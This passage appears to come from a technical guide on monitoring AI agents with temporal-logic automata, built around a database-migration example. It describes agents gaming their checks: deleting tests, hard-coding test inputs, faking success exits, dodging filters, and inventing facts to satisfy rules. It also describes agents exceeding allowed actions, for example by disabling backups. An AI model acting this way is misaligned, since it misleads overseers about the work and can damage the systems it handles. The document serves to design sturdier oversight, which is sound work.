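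Agents that write their own checks can weaken them more crudely. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes checks that only confirmed that the patch files existed, or that ignored the exit code showing that a test command had failed. The developers added filters for these tricks, but agents got around the filters with custom commands. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists other known methods, such as deleting tests, writing special cases for the test inputs and exiting early with a success message.

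Anand and colleagues found a similar weakness in SOP-Bench, a benchmark of office procedures. In its patient-intake tasks, an agent looks up facts such as a patient's insurance status and passes them to a registration tool. The benchmark's simulated tool ignores this input and returns the correct stored answer, and the scorer checks only that answer. In 68% of the "successful" runs by Qwen3 and 48% of those by Llama 3.1, the agent registered the patient with details that did not match the lookups. An automaton that accepts on the event "patient registered" would have accepted these runs too.

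An agent can also satisfy a rule by inventing the fact it requires. Agents without a shield did this when they made up an urgent reason for booking business class. The event "the request gives an urgent reason" would then be true. Progent, whose rules checked only the type of each argument, did not catch the invented reasons. DynaGuard's language-model judge blocked them in ten runs and allowed them in two.

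Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, call a check "self-attested" if the party under test controls the value the check reads. They remedy this by taking the value from somewhere else. Here, the urgent reason would come from the traveller's own message, and the comparison from the separate job that the company's engineers control. A good repair that changes the data format will then have to wait for the engineers to update that job.

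They should also test that the check can fail. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for long coding projects, tests interpreters for the Lua programming language partly on programs that must stop with an error, so an interpreter that runs everything to the end does not pass. Similarly, the company can plant a few wrong records in a test copy and confirm that the comparison reports them. A wrong date among them would have exposed the edited script.

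### Damage that no event records

An agent can reach all four milestones honestly and still do harm on the way. It might turn off the nightly backups to speed up the copy, or give its own account full access to every database and never revoke it. The trace is still b, c, v, s, because the automaton has no event for either action.

Agents exceed their instructions often enough to matter. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which coding agents with vague instructions for managing servers overstepped a limit on their actions in 56% to 68% of runs. It also cites a study in which human database administrators repaired 93.4% of faults safely, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

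Their own benchmark, in which agents repair faults in running applications, has a "safety gate" for this kind of damage. After each repair, a program restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to check that the repair holds. It also checks that protected data is intact and that the agent changed only what the task permitted. A repair that clears a queue by deleting its contents therefore fails even if the service recovers. The best agent passed both this gate and a test of the service's performance in 64.3% of trials.

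For the records task, the company could compare permissions, scheduled jobs and settings before and after the run. Someone has to list the allowed changes in advance, and a list that is too short will block useful repairs.

### Rules whose trigger never occurs

Suppose the overseer adds the rule G (m → F f), which requires the agent to correct every mismatch. Here m means that the comparison finds a mismatch, and f means that the agent has corrected it. The trace b, c, v, s satisfies the rule because it contains no m. The absence of m is the best possible outcome if the copy is perfect, but m is also absent if the script compares two empty tables.

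Researchers in model checking, which tests whether every behaviour of a system satisfies a formula, call this vacuity. *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* gives the example of the rule "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which holds in a system that never sends a request. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) traces the problem to a 1994 paper by Beatty and Bryant, who called it "antecedent failure".

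The same work explains a standard test that replaces one part of the formula with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and checks it again. If the formula still holds, that part made no difference. Replacing F f with "false" turns the rule into G ¬m, "no mismatch ever occurs". *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) applies this idea to single runs, which suits a monitor. The automaton for G ¬m has only two states, so the monitor can run it beside the main one and report "satisfied, but never triggered".

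Many of these reports will be harmless. For example, the rule that the agent must delete any exported files is vacuously satisfied whenever the agent exports nothing, and nobody needs to act on a report of this.

Vacuous checks are easy to miss in review because each condition looks correct. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 of them in their own catalogue of agent tasks, all in code that had passed review. In one task, an agent had to repair a set of accounts, and the check required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An agent could pass by deleting all the transactions. Another check was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for citations to a list of known law report series, so it passed an invented case from a series that was not on the list.

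The fix is to require that the thing being checked exists. For the records task, v could require that the comparison covered at least as many records as the old database held when the copy began. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that a minimum set too high rejects legitimate work. Here, it would reject a copy made after customers had deleted some of their accounts.

Fu and colleagues test each of their tasks with a correct repair, which must pass, and with an agent that does nothing, which must fail. That is a good routine, but it would not have exposed the flaw in the accounting check, because doing nothing left the accounts unbalanced and so would have failed as required. The writer also needs to try an agent that deletes everything.

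### Quality that yes-or-no events lose

Two runs can both end in "done" even if one interrupted service for ten seconds and the other for four hours. A cutoff in an event's definition has a similar effect. If v means "at least 99.9% of records match", a database of ten million records can contain 10,000 errors and still count as verified.

The simplest remedy is to turn the most important measurement into an event, such as "the interruption lasted less than five minutes", and require it at the end. The monitor can also track numbers alongside the automaton. Alamdari and colleagues' definitions of labellers and monitors allow scores as well as yes-or-no answers, so a report could include the match rate with the state. Fu and colleagues measure speed, errors and completed requests under new traffic for three minutes after the agent stops, and compare the results with those of a healthy system.

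In one *Multi-step SWE* task, an agent writes a program to lay out web pages. A program that gave every element the most common display setting would usually get that setting right, which could inflate an average score. The benchmark therefore gives credit for an element only if all its layout values are correct.

Each threshold is another decision for the overseer, and a strict one can reject good work. For example, a new database is often slow for its first few minutes because it has not yet loaded frequently used records into memory.

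### An overseer who has changed their mind

While the copy is running, the company agrees to sell the part of the business that serves these customers, and the buyer wants the records left where they are. If nobody tells the agent, it will verify the copy and switch the traffic. The trace is again b, c, v, s, and every verdict is correct for the approved task, although the company no longer wants that task done.

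The monitor can change its rules during the run if the overseer asks for a change, but the overseer may have forgotten that the task is still running. An approval can therefore have an expiry date. Suppose x marks the moment the approval turns two days old, and o means that the overseer confirms it again. The rule G (x → (¬s W o)), which has the same form as the rule for stale copies, then prevents the switch until the overseer confirms.

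Asking the overseer causes a delay if they are away, and it adds one more request that they may approve without thinking, so it makes sense to ask only before steps that are hard to undo.

### Rejecting a good repair

The automaton can also be too strict. Suppose the backup fails because the disk is full. The agent finds that the hosting company can build the new database as a live replica and leave the old one untouched, so the old one would serve as the backup. But the trace is c, v, s, and the first event takes the automaton from q0 to the trap.

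This error is visible when the check before the run rejects the plan, but it is harder to see when the agent avoids rejection by spending hours on a backup that nobody needs.

Anand and colleagues point out that if a procedure allows someone to waive a step, the formula must include the waiver. An obligation F q becomes F (q ∨ r), where r is the condition for waiving it. In the records task, the first constraint becomes ¬c W (b ∨ w), where w means that the overseer has waived the backup. The labeller must take w from the overseer's own message, because the agent could otherwise invent a waiver as easily as an urgent reason. The waiver must also come before the copy. The trace c, w, v, s still ends in the trap, so accepting a late waiver requires changing the formula.

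Alternatively, the writer could define b by its purpose, as "an untouched second set of the records exists". That covers a backup, a snapshot and a replica, but it is harder to check and gives an agent more ways to produce the event without the protection the overseer wanted. A broader definition therefore accepts more good repairs but also more bad ones. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), reviewers may approve both changes that close a loophole and changes that relax an excessive restriction.

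### The theorem on unhackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that, in reinforcement learning, it is usually impossible to find a specification that is simpler than the overseer's real wishes and never leads an agent astray.

They compare a true reward R₁ with a proxy R₂, the reward that someone actually uses. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, and J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the total rewards it can expect under each. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

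J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Moving from π′ to π increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may assign two policies equal value when the true reward does not.

In one of their examples, a person wants a robot to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and values each equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

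The main theorem concerns sets of policies that contain an open set, which roughly means that some policy in the set can change slightly in any direction without leaving it. The set of all policies, including those that act at random, has this property. On any such set, two unhackable rewards must rank all policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with the rewards as weights. If two rewards weight these frequencies differently, some small change to the policy raises one total and lowers the other. The theorem still applies when we consider only policies that score well on the proxy, because that set also contains an open set.

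The result is more hopeful for finite sets of policies. If the policies do not all behave alike, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to that reward.

To apply this to a task automaton, let the proxy be 1 for an accepted run and 0 for any other. Pairing each situation with the automaton's state, as in the product automaton, makes this a reward of the type the theorem covers. Suppose the overseer prefers every accepted run to every rejected one, so the proxy never ranks a run above one the overseer prefers. One repair has a 90% chance of an excellent result worth 10 and a 10% chance of failure worth 0. Another always produces a slow but acceptable database worth 1. The proxy ranks the second repair higher because its chance of acceptance is 100% rather than 90%, but the overseer would prefer the first, which is worth 9 on average.

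A short list of repairs with predictable results is closer to the finite case. Of the four repairs to the records task, the automaton accepts the export and the framework but rejects the rerun and the restored backup. If the overseer prefers both accepted repairs to both rejected ones, the proxy is unhackable on this list, though it can't rank exporting above building a framework. If the overseer would rather stay on the old database than have the framework built, the proxy is hackable.

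The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and a true reward that depends only on the current situation and action, but such a reward may not describe an overseer's wishes. It proves only that a bad pair of policies exists. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward may never lead to hacking in practice, and that their definition includes harmless cases, such as when the proxy undervalues an excellent policy that no agent would ever find.

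The risk depends on how much pressure the agent is under to reach acceptance. A monitor that only reports its verdict adds little pressure, preventing the agent from finishing until the automaton accepts adds some, and training the agent on the verdict adds a lot. Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting either the set of policies or the amount of optimization, which favours choosing from a short list of repairs over letting an agent search until one passes.

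*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such pressure in 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. Agents could run visible tests of each feature as often as they liked. Hidden tests combined the same features without adding requirements. Every model scored near the maximum on the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. One agent submitted a 2,900-line "compiler" that hard-coded the test inputs. The 90th percentile of the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Giving agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap.

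*Countdown-Code* (2026) cautions that failing hidden tests does not by itself prove reward hacking, since the agent may have made mistakes. Either way, the failure matters to an overseer deciding whether to accept the work.

### Richer events, reviews and audits

Adding detail to events works well against known failures. When a rule required the registration details to match the lookups, none of the successful SOP-Bench runs under MENTOR's prompt shield contained the error. *Multi-step SWE* looked for unknown failures by attacking its own checks. It added a new check for each successful attack and tested that check against both the attack and correct solutions.

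It is hard to know when to stop adding events. After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their checks, none of 209 deliberately damaged results passed. When they damaged the results in new ways without changing the checks, 23.3% passed. Adding events also causes more labelling errors and sends more good repairs to the trap state.

An independent review of the result can catch failures that nobody wrote an event for. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) tested language models as reviewers of other agents' code. The reviewers blocked most submissions that had gamed the tests, but most reviewers accepted more bad submissions when they could see that the tests had passed. A reviewer of the records task should therefore examine the new database before learning that the automaton has reached "done".

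If the company requires both the automaton and the reviewer to accept, adding the reviewer can't let more bad work through. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove this without assuming anything about the reviewer's quality. But the two together wrongly reject more good work. Suppose the automaton accepts 100 runs, of which ten are bad. A reviewer who catches seven of the bad runs and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones lets three bad runs through and sends back four or five good ones.

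Auditing a random sample is cheaper but can miss rare problems. If 2% of accepted runs are bad, a company has to audit about 150 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A company that moves its records only once can sample records instead of runs. Checking 300 records at random gives a 95% chance of finding an error if 1% of them are wrong, but only a 26% chance if 0.1% are wrong. The auditor should choose the sample after the agent has finished, so that the agent can't prepare those records specially.

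*The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that no single method can settle whether a coding agent has done what people wanted, because nobody can measure intent directly. The automaton is safest as one required test among several. The task ends when the automaton accepts, the damage checks pass and the overseer or an independent reviewer has looked at the result. For a small job that is easy to undo, the automaton and an occasional audit may be enough. The overseer can also waive the requirement that the automaton accept, as they would for the replica that needs no backup.
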